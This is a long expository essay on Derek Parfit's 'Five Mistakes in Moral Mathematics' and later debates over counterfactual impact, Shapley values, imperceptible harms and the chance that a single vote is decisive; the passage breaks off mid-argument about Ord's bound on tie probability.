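# Parfit's five mistakes in moral mathematics and their use in effective altruism

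## What the chapter argues, and its first two cases: rescuers and killers

"Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In it he argues against the common belief that when very many people could help, one person's help makes no difference. People say this about voting, taking the bus instead of driving, and catching fewer fish from a lake that is running out of them. Parfit thought this belief does a lot of damage.

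The mistakes do harm in many-person prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better for himself by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off if all choose selfishly than if none do. Two people might strike a deal, but two million usually can't, so Parfit looked to moral motives, such as concern for others, reluctance to free-ride, or the habit of asking "What if everyone did that?" If one contribution does nothing for anyone, concern for others gives no reason to make it. The other motives weaken too, because someone who withholds a useless contribution takes nothing from anybody and can happily wish that everyone else would do the same.

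Parfit finds five mistakes in the way people reason about such cases:

1. They credit each contributor to a joint result with an equal part of it (the share-of-the-total view).
2. They look only at the effects of a single act and ignore the effects of the set of acts it belongs to.
3. They ignore very small chances, even when a great many people stand to gain or lose, or when people will run the same small risk a great many times.
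4. They ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. They ignore effects on very large numbers of people because nobody could notice them.

Most of the argument concerns consequentialism, the view that what an act's results are, or can be expected to be, settles whether it is right. Parfit thought that other moral theories should take the point as well, since any plausible theory sometimes tells people to do what would help most. When the results are uncertain, a consequentialist goes by expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives counts as five lives. (Parfit's own phrase is "expected benefit".)

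Sums like these are common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with given resources. Côté and Steuwer (2022) write in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that the movement requires donors to maximise the beneficial impact of what they give. To do that, donors need a way to work out how much of a joint result one donor's money achieved, and Parfit starts with the same problem.

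### Rescuers

In the First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft as flood-water rises. Four people standing on a platform would weigh just enough to raise the lift and bring the miners up. Parfit imagines he is one of five possible rescuers. If he goes elsewhere, he can save ten other people by himself, and the other four will still save the miners.

Suppose he joins anyway. On the share-of-the-total view, five people have saved a hundred lives, so each has saved twenty. That is more than the ten he could have saved otherwise, so on this view he should join. But the other four could have saved the miners without him, so ten people die needlessly.

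A defender of the view could revise it by subtracting from Parfit's share whatever his arrival takes from the others' shares. The other four would each have had a share of twenty-five lives, but his arrival reduces this to twenty, so they lose five each and twenty in total. Subtracting that from his own share of twenty leaves zero, so he should save the ten instead.

The Second Rescue Mission is a counterexample to the revised view. This time the hundred people die unless all four potential rescuers join. Parfit could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the joint rescue is twenty-five, and his joining doesn't reduce anyone else's share, so the revised view implies that he should save the fifty. If he does, a hundred people die instead of fifty. The repair here is to also count whatever his joining adds to the others' shares. Without him the other three save nobody, and with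 him they get twenty-five each, so his total is seventy-five plus his own twenty-five, or a hundred.

Each of the four rescuers now counts as saving all hundred lives, so nothing remains of the idea of a share. Parfit accepted this, because each does save a hundred with the help of the others. He put the resulting view more simply as (C6), one of his numbered claims about what consequentialists should believe. On this view, an act benefits someone if that person ends up better off than if the agent had acted otherwise, and the act that benefits people most is the one followed by the greatest sum of benefits minus losses. It doesn't matter how many other people's acts also helped to cause the result.

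(C6) departs from ordinary speech. Suppose a man can save either J's life or K's arm, and he knows that someone else will certainly save J if he doesn't, while nobody else can save K's arm. We would ordinarily say that he gives J an enormous benefit by saving J's life. According to (C6), he gives J no benefit, and he ought to save K's arm. That seems right as a guide to action, even if one objects to this use of the word "benefit". Parfit was not the first to reason this way. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, notes that Donald Regan rejected "contributory" consequences in favour of "marginal" ones, meaning the difference that one act makes, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980).

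### Killers

(C6) faces a problem in what Parfit calls Case One, where X and Y shoot him at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Without X's shot, Parfit would still have died, and the same is true of Y's, so (C6) implies that neither man harms him. This is overdetermination, in which more people act than the result needs, so no single act is necessary.

Some philosophers would reject (C6) here. Parfit kept it and thought the mistake was to consider acts one at a time. He claims (C7) that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, an act that benefits no one may be what a person ought to do because it is one of a set of acts that together benefit people. On this view, X and Y act wrongly because together they kill their victim.

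That raises the question of who counts as "together". Parfit uses two poisoning cases to show why the question needs an answer. In Case Two, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. In Case Three, X again poisons him, but Y kills him only because he is about to die anyway and the same act will save someone else's life. Parfit thinks Y acts wrongly in Case Two and rightly in Case Three, although Y's act affects him the same way in both cases.

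According to (C8), the people who together harm someone are the smallest group whose members would have spared the victim if every one of them had acted differently. In Case Three that is X alone, because Y would have left Parfit alone if X had not poisoned him. In Case Two it is both X and Y. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the people who harmed him.

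The Third Rescue Mission is a problem for this rule. Five people stand on the platform where four would be enough, so the miners would still be saved if any one of them left, but would drown if any two did. Ten different pairs therefore qualify as the smallest group whose absence would doom the miners, and no single group can be credited with the rescue. Parfit's solution, (C13), is that someone has no moral reason to join a group of helpers if he believes it is already too large, or would be if he joined. A group is too large if it could lose a member without any loss to the people it helps. A fifth rescuer who sees four people on the platform therefore has no moral reason to join them.

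There is also a second reason to look beyond single acts. Suppose two people must each choose between (1) and (2), with these results:

| | You do (1) | You do (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **I do (1)** | Second-best | Bad |
| **I do (2)** | Bad | Best |

If both do (1), each has done the best he could given what the other did, since switching alone would have made things worse. But together they have missed the best result. Under (C9), it is not enough for a person to do whichever available act has the best consequences. He ought also to have asked whether he belongs to a group that could have done better, and he ought to have persuaded the group to do so if he could.

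### Objections to (C7)

The philosopher Frank Jackson defended the practice that Parfit calls a mistake. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation* (Petersson 2004) sets out Jackson's objections and tries to answer them.

One objection concerns the poisoner cases. Jackson points out that Y spares the victim a painful death in Case Two and saves a third party in Case Three. A consequentialist shouldn't care who gets the benefit, so if Y acts rightly in one case, he acts rightly in the other. Petersson replies that Y does the victim no net good in Case Two, but this is hard to reconcile with Parfit's text, in which the pain avoided outweighs the few minutes lost. A better answer, which Petersson takes from Eggleston, is that in Case Three Y kills only because X has already poisoned the victim. This answer fits (C8), but it makes the wrongness of Y's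 act depend on what Y would have done if there had been no poison, which is odd for a theory about effects.

Jackson also asks what difference it would make if X did not shoot in Case One. The victim would still die, and the only change would be that Y did all the killing. Condemning X for joining in seems to require caring about who does the killing, which consequentialists are not supposed to do. And if Y's bullet arrives a moment too late, Jackson thinks, Parfit must treat Y as innocent, so that guilt depends on which bullet stopped the heart. Petersson has a good reply to this last point, because (C6) and (C8) depend only on what would have happened otherwise, so the order of the bullets doesn't matter.

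But Petersson questions Parfit's claim that X and Y together harm the victim because he would have lived had neither fired. Parfit compares what happened with a world in which neither man fires, but the set of two shots would also be missing from a world in which only one fires, and there the victim still dies. So it isn't clear that the set harms anyone under (C6). Petersson would rather say that each shot is wrong because it starts a process that would have killed the victim by itself. On this account, an act belongs to the set because of what it tends to cause, and mere membership has no moral weight.

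Eggleston finds an inconsistency in Parfit's position. He argues that the share-of-the-total view goes wrong in the First Rescue Mission because it gives Parfit a reason to join a rescue that doesn't need him. The view treats taking part as something that matters in itself, and so does (C7). Petersson answers that taking part might matter a little, but less than an equal share of the lives. (C13) also helps, since it removes any reason to join a rescue party that is already big enough, but it covers only benefits. A superfluous rescuer gets no credit, while a superfluous killer gets full blame. Most people would probably accept both verdicts, but Parfit gives no argument for treating the two cases differently.

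Parfit's view also runs into trouble when each benefit is too small to notice. In such cases he advises joining the group whose members together do the most good, rather than maximising the difference one makes oneself. Michael Otsuka argues in *The paradox of group beneficence* (1991) that Parfit's defence of this advice implies either that each outcome is less beneficial than itself or that "less beneficial than" is not transitive. If it is not transitive, A could be less beneficial than B, and B than C, without A being less beneficial than C.

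In real cases, it is hard to know which acts make up the set. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, notes that governments and companies escape blame by denying that the other harmful acts took place. About 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants struggled to prove that they had received all the exposures that together would cause the damage. Courts were more generous in a Michigan case over the drug DES, where nobody could tell which manufacturer had supplied which victim, so the court divided liability by market share. Eggleston cites the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, under which each of two sufficient causes of a single injury is responsible for all of it. The law thus allows for something like (C7), though legal liability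 is only a rough guide to moral wrongness.

### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit did not drop the appeal to sets of acts at once. In *Comments* (1986), his reply to critics two years after the book, he still preferred, according to Petersson, to explain the wrongness of imperceptible harms by the set of acts that together cause them.

By March 1988 Parfit had reversed himself. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a draft that opens by recalling the chapter, says: "the mistake was mine: we never need to appeal to these effects". He called the draft very rough, left one section as a sketch and never finished it, so it is better evidence of what he had come to doubt than of a settled theory.

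The retraction rests on a distinction between two senses of "right". An act is objectively right if it is what a person ought to do given all the facts, and subjectively right if it is what he ought to do given what he has reason to believe. Parfit's example is another flooded mine. Ten men are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing gate 2 does the reverse. Closing gate 3 saves nine either way. Closing gate 3 is certain to be objectively wrong, since closing one of the other gates would have saved all ten. But it is still plainly the thing to do, because it saves nine lives, while closing either of the other gates saves an expected five.

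Parfit now says that the two shooters acted wrongly together in the objective sense, but that neither did so individually. In the ordinary, subjective sense, each acted wrongly if he had reason to think that his shot would kill. If they had agreed to shoot, and each knew that the other would, each had acted wrongly earlier by making it likely that the other would fire. If there was no agreement but some chance, however slight, that the other would hold back, each should have held back himself, because that could not make things worse and might save a life. None of these judgements depends on (C7).

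In the remaining case, each man was certain that the other would shoot, and they had no agreement. Here Parfit can appeal only to their motives, which may deserve blame. (C7) was meant to condemn exactly this case, so giving it up is a real drawback. How much this matters depends on whether anybody is ever that certain. Jackson thought real killers could not be. Petersson disagrees about the general point and cites the collapse of the Newfoundland cod stock, where the fish may well have vanished just as fast without any given crew.

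The same is true of (C9). In the coordination problem above, two consequentialists who know the results can each predict that the other will aim for the best one. Even if one of them thinks the other is equally likely to choose either act, he should aim for the best result, since an even chance of it is worth more than an even chance of the second-best. Parfit also argues that the appeal to sets depends on the effects of single acts. We need to know whose acts had real effects to say who belongs to the group, and how much a person's joining would add to say how strong his reason to join is. He did think that considering what "we" are doing might still help people take small harms seriously. None of these arguments affects (C6).

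### Counterfactual impact and Shapley values

Effective altruists measure good much as (C6) does. In *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that what a person achieves is the difference between what happens as a result of their actions and what would have happened anyway, which is called their counterfactual impact. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* starts from this passage.

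These figures do not always sum to the total achieved. In the Second Rescue Mission, each of four people has a counterfactual impact of a hundred lives, which makes four hundred, but there were only a hundred people to save. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus and would have done so without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) proposes a replacement from cooperative game theory, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. A person's credit is the amount the total rises when they arrive, averaged over every order in which the participants could have arrived. The credits always sum to the total, and nobody gains by waiting to go last. People in identical positions get equal credit, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

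By the same method, X and Y get half a death each. This is a poor way to divide blame, and Parfit had rejected it in his 1988 draft, where he denies that there is a fixed quantity of blame to share between the two murderers.

Sempere's main argument, though, is about choice. Twenty people can all join a project that needs every one of them and is worth 100, or each can work alone on something worth 10. Sempere says that if they all maximize counterfactual impact, they join and produce 100. If they go by Shapley value, each compares a credit of 5 for joining with 10 for working alone, so they all work alone and produce 200 in total. But this is Parfit's coordination problem with more people. Someone who maximizes counterfactual impact joins only if he expects the other nineteen to join. If they have already committed, he is right to join, since leaving would cut the total from 100 to 10. Going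 by Shapley value gives the better result only if everyone switches together.

The Second Rescue Mission is a harder test. The rescue succeeds only when the fourth person arrives, and each of the four comes last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of twenty-five lives. Parfit could save fifty elsewhere. If he compares those two numbers, he goes elsewhere and the hundred people die. Used in this simple way, the Shapley value amounts to the share-of-the-total view. It also gives the wrong answer in the First Rescue Mission, where he would be credited with twenty lives for joining and ten for leaving.

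In their defence, the Effective Altruism Forum's topic article, *Shapley values*, recommends them partly as an adjustment that stops several donors from claiming the same result. Credits that add up to the correct total suit that purpose. It is less clear that they should guide decisions, because they change with how one counts the participants. Sempere shows this with an invented example in which an NGO's reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one agent, the NGO gets credit for 250,000 of them. If it counts as ten agencies, the NGO gets credit for only about 45,000, even though its reminders and the number of people vaccinated are the same.

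The stronger reply is that the simple calculation leaves out what Parfit could have done instead. When Sempere works out the credit for a charity that draws in another funder's money, he counts what the funder would otherwise have done with it. If we do the same for Parfit, he adds the fifty lives he could save alone when he arrives first, second or third. When he arrives last, he gives up the chance to save fifty people elsewhere and completes a rescue of a hundred, which the other three could not have managed without him.

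That last arrival adds a hundred lives, so his average is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) ÷ 4, or 62.5. This is more than the fifty he would get credit for by leaving, so he joins. The answer stays right for other numbers. If he could save *x* people alone, his credit for joining is (3*x* + 100) ÷ 4, which exceeds *x* whenever *x* is below a hundred. Applying (C6) leads to the same choice with a single comparison, since he should join if the rescue saves more people than he could save alone.

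## Thirsty men and harmless torturers: effects too small to notice

The fourth and fifth mistakes are to ignore an act's effects on a great many people because the effect on each is very small, or because nobody could notice it. Parfit argues against both with the same cases, but the fifth also raises the question of whether a harm that nobody can notice is a harm at all. He means harms that are themselves unnoticeable, not harms whose causes are hidden. Radiation may give someone cancer many years later without anyone tracing the cause, but the patient notices the cancer.

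### Drops of Water

In Parfit's Drops of Water, a case adapted from one by Jonathan Glover, a thousand wounded, intensely thirsty men lie in the desert, and a thousand altruists each have a pint of water. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart that will be driven to the men, who will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit assumes that the water only relieves the men's pain and does nothing for their health, because the claim that a benefit must be noticeable is most plausible for pain relief. He also assumes that a man who will get at least a tenth of a pint can't notice another thousandth. If a man could notice it, we would only need to imagine more men and more altruists.

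Suppose a hundred altruists have already poured in their pints. The other nine hundred plainly should too, but someone who makes the fifth mistake can't say why, because no further pint will make a difference that anyone notices. Parfit rejects the explanation that each altruist in effect gives one man a full pint. The men share the water equally, so no single altruist gives any man a pint when he would otherwise have got nothing.

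The puzzle comes from two assumptions, both of which sound reasonable:

- (A) Someone's pain cannot become better or worse if he could not possibly notice any difference.
- (B) "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains: if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second as a third, the first is at least as bad as the third.

In Outcome 100, only the first hundred altruists contribute. If one more contributes, the men notice no difference, so by (A) their pain in Outcome 101 is at least as bad as in Outcome 100. Their pain in Outcome 102 is likewise at least as bad as in Outcome 101, and therefore, by (B), at least as bad as in Outcome 100. After nine hundred steps we reach Outcome 1,000, in which every man drinks a whole pint and his pain is at least as bad as it was when he drank a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so we must reject either (A) or (B).

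Parfit gives up (A). He says that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or wants it to stop more strongly. People make small mistakes when they report on their own experiences, and he sees no reason why they couldn't make them about this too. Shrader-Frechette objects that allowing for mistakes about pain is not enough to preserve transitivity. But Parfit only needs the mistakes to show that pain can change without the person noticing. If it can, each drop can relieve the pain a little, and the argument fails at its first step.

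Someone who keeps (A) has to give up (B) and say that nine hundred pints relieve a great deal of pain although no single pint relieves any. On that view, too, the altruists should pour in their water, because of the pints' combined effect. So Parfit concludes that the fifth mistake is a mistake whether or not we keep (A).

### The torturers

In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each already in mild pain when the day begins. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim's instrument. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Nobody would excuse the torturer because each turn was harmless on its own, since he made all thousand himself.

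The Harmless Torturers instead each press a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If (A) is false, we can condemn each torturer by adding up his effects. He makes a thousand people suffer very slightly more, which comes to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. If (A) is true, he makes nobody suffer more, so we can condemn him only for what the torturers do together.

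Parfit wrote two principles for this purpose. (C10) applies when the best outcome is the one in which people benefit most. Suppose the members of a group would benefit other people if enough of them acted in a certain way, and would benefit them most if they all did. Then each member who knows these facts and believes that enough of the others will act in that way ought to do so too. (C12) is the counterpart for harm. If the members would cause suffering if enough of them acted in a certain way, and the most suffering if they all did, then any member who knows this and believes that enough of the others will act does wrong by joining in.

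These principles run into trouble if (A) is true. The victims would then suffer just as much if one torturer stayed at home, so it isn't clear that the torturers cause the most suffering by all taking part. Parfit raises this objection but says only that answering it would take a complicated qualification. As the philosopher Julia Nefsky notes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, he later admitted, in 1986, that his principles about who belongs to the group exclude acts that make no difference by themselves, which are the acts he wanted to include.

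Since Parfit rejects (A), he could have relied on addition. He hesitated because of a case he called the Single Torturer, in which only one torturer turns up for work one morning. Through natural causes, the victims are already in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. The torturer presses his button, knowing that this will have the effect of the five hundred and first turn. Parfit was inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, addition can't explain why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly, because the Single Torturer does the same thing with the same effects. So Parfit thought it less controversial to appeal to what the group does. He admitted that if the Single Torturer does nothing wrong, the fifth mistake is only a special case of the second, and it may be unfair to accuse people of making five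 mistakes.

When Parfit gave up appeals to sets of acts in 1988, he lost this less controversial explanation. The remaining explanation is that each torturer's tiny effects add up to a great harm, which implies that the Single Torturer acts wrongly too. This seems acceptable, because if unnoticed pain is real pain, he causes about as much pain in one morning as a torturer in the Bad Old Days did.

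Adding up small effects is easier to accept in Parfit's practical examples, which don't require anyone to believe in unnoticeable pain. In one, many fishermen share a lake. Each catches more if he doesn't limit himself, but this lowers the total catch by a much larger number. Because he takes only a trivial amount from each of the others, they all think it permissible, and after a few seasons they can't feed their children. In another, commuters who drive instead of taking the bus save themselves some time, but each might delay a thousand other people by two seconds, which adds up to more than half an hour. Parfit thought that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does a lot of harm gives somebody an obvious reason to complain.

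### Kagan's argument that such cases are impossible

Philosophers call this the collective harm problem, or the inefficacy problem, in which many acts together cause harm but no single one seems to make a difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, agrees with Parfit that each act can matter but doubts his explanation in the case of pain. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so Kagan finds it hard to see how it could get worse without feeling worse. Turning one more switch may make the victim's neurons fire faster, but that isn't bad in itself.

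Kagan distinguishes two kinds of case. In a triggering case, most acts change nothing, but an act that crosses a threshold changes a great deal. Each act then has some chance of doing serious harm, so it can be wrong on expected-value grounds. In an imperceptible-difference case, each act changes something too slightly for anyone affected to notice. If unnoticed changes don't matter, the expected harm of each act is zero. Kagan responds by denying that acts could together cause pain if none of them made a noticeable difference.

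He imagines one victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. With no switches on, the victim feels nothing, and if asked whether he is in pain he answers "no". By hypothesis, he can't tell the difference between no switches and one, so with one switch on he must still answer "no". The same reasoning applies to each further switch, so he must still answer "no" when all thousand are on. This contradicts the stipulation that he is then in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can perceive. The argument works for any number of switches, so using a million instead of a thousand wouldn't help.

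Kagan doesn't expect the answer to jump from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". The victim might begin to hesitate, or report mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten. Kagan also allows that two neighbouring states, such as those with 66 and 67 switches on, might seem the same when the victim compares them directly, even though only the first feels like having none on. If someone refuses to call this a perceptible difference, Kagan is content to say that the two states still feel different.

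That concession brings Kagan close to Parfit, who also thought that pain could get worse without the victim being able to tell. But Parfit thought each torturer could make every victim slightly worse off, while Kagan thinks a torturer might change nothing, if his switch falls between the steps at which the feeling changes. The expected harm is about the same on both views.

### Nefsky's reply and the defence of tiny contributions

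Nefsky answered Kagan in the same year. She concludes, as she puts it in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. One of her arguments uses a meter that shows voltage only in whole kilovolts. Somebody raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Once the voltage is within the meter's margin of error of a kilovolt, the display could switch from 0 to 1 at any moment. When it does, the cause is probably something mechanical or environmental, so we can't say that the display would have stayed at 0 without the last nanovolt. The torture victim might be like the meter. His answer has to change at some point, but the change needn't depend on the switch just flipped.

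In a blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that this example rests on confusing the last nanovolt added with the nanovolt on which the change depended. If we hold fixed everything else in and around the meter at that moment, there is still a lowest voltage at which the display would have changed. Whoever brought the voltage up to that level made the difference, even if they did so earlier. This seems right. If the display is partly random, each nanovolt can still make the change slightly more likely, which is enough for an expected-value calculation.

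Nefsky's other argument is about vagueness. Kagan thinks that in an overfished lake some particular fish is one too many, but Nefsky replies that there may be no sharp boundary between a stock that can replenish itself and one that can't. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain of sand seems to turn a few grains into a heap. Chappell answers that only the word "healthy" is vague. The condition of the stock is what matters to the village, and it gets a little worse with each fish, or with every few fish. Similarly, he says there may be no exact point at which a sensation starts to count as "painful", but how much it hurts is a matter of degree.

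This reply assumes that nothing of basic moral importance is vague, and one of Chappell's readers challenged that assumption with an example of Nefsky's. Two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, and one of them gets a single drop more. It is hard to believe this is even slightly unfair. Fairness seems to require only rough equality, and "rough" is vague. Chappell suggested that each drop might make the division very slightly less fair, or that there might be a sharp line that nobody can locate, but he admitted that he had no conclusive argument.

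So Kagan's conclusion looks secure for pain and less secure for values such as fairness. His argument is weaker, since a change in someone's answer about how they feel is only evidence that the feeling has changed. Gunnemyr (2024) similarly judges in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky exposes serious shortcomings in the argument but does not show that the conclusion is wrong. Kagan also has support from Zach Barnett and several others, who argue, as Asker notes in *The problem of collective impact* (2023), that every such case must contain thresholds because denying this leads to paradox or inconsistency.

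Nefsky thinks that even if every act has some chance of making a difference, the difference may be too small to give much of a reason. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another of Chappell's posts, discusses her one-victim version of the Harmless Torturers. Each torturer's expected harm is about a thousandth of the total, so some small pleasure or convenience might outweigh it. But this can be true of every torturer only if their thousand gains add up to more than the victim's agony. Anyone who still finds the torture wrong is objecting to the idea that many small gains can outweigh one person's agony. That is a serious objection to consequentialism, but it isn't about whether a single act makes a difference.

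### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to reject the assumption that an act can do something useful towards an outcome only if it might make a difference to it. Someone who votes for a candidate, she observes, often thinks of the vote as a bit of progress towards getting her elected, without imagining that the result will turn on it. Nefsky worked this out in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), and James Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* quotes her conditions. Suppose that an act of a certain type, X, could be part of what causes an outcome, Y. The act could help to bring Y about if and only if, at the time of acting, Y might still fail to happen at least partly for want of acts of that type. This contains three conditions:

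1. Y might happen.
2. Y might not happen.
3. If Y doesn't happen, part of the reason might be that there were too few acts of type X.

Asker adds a condition that Nefsky leaves implicit, that Y might also occur at least partly because there were enough such acts.

The conditions are meant to exclude useless contributions. Suppose a driver has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, after which parking is free, and then puts in more money. The police see a time past six on the meter and don't give her a ticket, so the extra coins are part of the cause. But she was never going to get a ticket for lack of money in the meter, so the coins didn't help. In the Drops of Water, by contrast, when an altruist decides whether to give his pint, the men might still go on suffering because too few people gave water. According to Nefsky, that possibility gives him a reason to pour it in, even if his own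 pint can't change how anyone feels.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that every solution needs some claim of this kind. She criticises Jan-Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren's proposal that people have a reason to contribute simply because adding to the stock of water, money or emissions makes them part of the group that causes the result. She imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells four-dollar granola bars and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten, and a third has only a quarter. Together the first two can buy three bars, and adding the quarter buys nothing more. On the participation view, the third person still has a moral reason to put it in, which is hard to believe. An altruist would also have as good a reason to add one drop as to add his whole pint, although a drop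 from everyone wouldn't relieve the men's thirst. He would have the same reason to pour even if he knew that a perfectly reliable machine would fill the cart anyway.

These are good objections to the participation view, but they don't favour helping over expected value. An expected-value calculation also gives no reason to add the quarter or to top up a cart that will be full regardless.

Fanciullo tests the helping account by replacing the other altruists. In one case, a single mechanism will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding one more pint seems pointless to him, yet Nefsky's conditions appear to hold, because the men might go on suffering for lack of water. Nefsky could answer that a mechanism doesn't act, so there is no shortage of acts. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 mechanisms that each hold one pint and are exactly as likely to release it as the altruists were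 to give theirs. That answer implies there is no reason to contribute here, even if everyone else on earth will die without the water. He also imagines people who don't intend to give but are standing on a slippery floor and will probably spill their pints into the cart. Their spills count as acts, so the account gives a reason to contribute. He thinks that if it matters at all who or what else contributes, what matters is whether they intend to.

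His cases seriously challenge Nefsky's view only if we accept that one more pint relieves nobody's pain. Someone who follows Parfit in rejecting (A) can say that a pint shared among ten thousand thirsty men does about a pint's worth of good, whether the other pints come from altruists, machines or clumsy misers.

Asker argues that Nefsky's account is open to the objection Nefsky raised against expected value, that it sometimes gives only a feeble reason to help. Nefsky accepts that the strength of the reason depends on how important the outcome is, how much the act could contribute and how far the outcome is still open. Someone deciding whether to buy meat may have only a small chance of making a small contribution, and so a reason just as feeble. The account also has trouble with single drops, because if the relevant type of act is "giving water", giving a drop is an act of that type. Asker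 allows that Nefsky could say the reason is stronger for a whole pint, which would go a long way towards answering this objection.

On Nefsky's view, someone who can help to limit climate change has to refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but not at every opportunity, so any particular Sunday drive may be permissible. That fits how most people think about such duties, but it leaves open how strong the reason to help is on a given occasion. Presumably the reason should grow with the good that a contribution can be expected to do, since people with limited time and money have to choose between ways of helping. But a reason proportional to expected benefit disappears in exactly the cases Nefsky designed her account for, where one more act has no chance of making anything better. To keep a reason in those cases, she has to let its strength depend on something other than expected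 benefit.

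## Voters, nuclear engineers and chicken buyers: small chances of a large effect

Some acts will almost certainly change nothing but have a tiny chance of changing a great deal. The third mistake on Parfit's list is to treat such a chance as no chance at all. Chappell calls this "rounding to zero" in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021). It is a plainer error than ignoring imperceptible effects because, as Parfit points out, one can plausibly claim that an imperceptible benefit isn't a benefit, but not that a very small chance isn't a chance.

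### Parfit's voter and his engineers

Parfit considers a voter in an American presidential election who lives in a large state that could go either way. Following several earlier writers, he puts the voter's chance of deciding the result at one in 100 million. One candidate, Superior, would do more for Americans on average than the other, Inferior, although some Americans would lose by it. Parfit takes there to be 200 million Americans. If *b* is the average net benefit to each of them from Superior's election, and *c* is the cost of voting, the expected benefit of voting is:

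(*b* × 200,000,000) ÷ 100,000,000 − *c* = 2*b* − *c*

So voting is worthwhile if Superior's election would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up by voting. If voting takes an hour that the voter values at $20, the election only has to benefit the average American by more than $10 over a whole term. Parfit thought one would have to be pretty cynical to doubt that. Voting isn't worthwhile for a selfish voter, who would count only a hundred-millionth of what he stood to gain.

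His other example is about nuclear engineers. Parfit grants that if only one life is at stake, a one-in-a-million risk may not be worth worrying about. The same chance of killing a million people amounts to one expected death, and nobody would want an engineer to ignore it. Suppose engineers ignore every chance of one in a million or less, and each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If the risk is run a million times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run the risk that many times in ten days. After thirty days, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 95%.

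The engineers' rule is bad even for someone who refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge harms, because the chance of harm is 63% when the rule is judged as a whole rather than for one component on one day. Repetition doesn't make the voter's chance large in this way. Someone who votes in fifteen presidential elections still has only about one chance in seven million of ever deciding one. The case for voting therefore depends entirely on the number of people affected, and on being willing to multiply that number by a tiny probability. Donors who hope to prevent human extinction reason in the same way, sometimes with much smaller chances.

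### The chance of a decisive vote

Parfit's figure of one in 100 million for the chance that a single vote decides the election now looks too low for a close state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state forecasts from the week before the 2008 election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. They estimated that the average American voter had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about one in 10 million. With some 300 million Americans, that makes the expected benefit 30*b* instead of 2*b*.

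Silver's 2024 forecast implied a still higher chance that one vote in Pennsylvania would decide the election. Adding one percentage point to Kamala Harris's margin there, or about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of becoming president by about two percentage points, or roughly one in 3.4 million per vote.

The political philosopher Jason Brennan had reached a very different answer in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), about one in 10²⁶⁵⁹. Ord explains in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that Brennan's model treats every voter as a toss of the same coin, with, say, a 50.5% chance of landing for one candidate. Over more than a hundred million tosses, that candidate's share will be almost exactly 50.5%, so a tie is practically impossible, but so is any upset. The philosopher Zach Barnett calculates in *Utilitarianism and Voting* that the model makes an upset about as likely as a one-in-a-million event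 happening 442 times in a row. With a perfectly fair coin, the same model gives a chance of about one in the square root of the number of voters, which is far too high. Both calculations assume a known bias, but nobody knows the coin's bias before the election.

Instead of using the coin, Ord assumes only that the probability curve for a candidate's share of the vote has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of 50%, so on at least one side the curve never falls as it approaches the middle. That side has a total probability of at least *p*, the underdog's chance of winning, spread over about *n*/2 possible results, where *n* is the number of other voters. A tie is at least as likely as any of these results, so its chance is at least *p* ÷ (*n*/2), or 2*p*/*n*. This minimum is 1/*n* in an even race and 1/(5*n*) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning.

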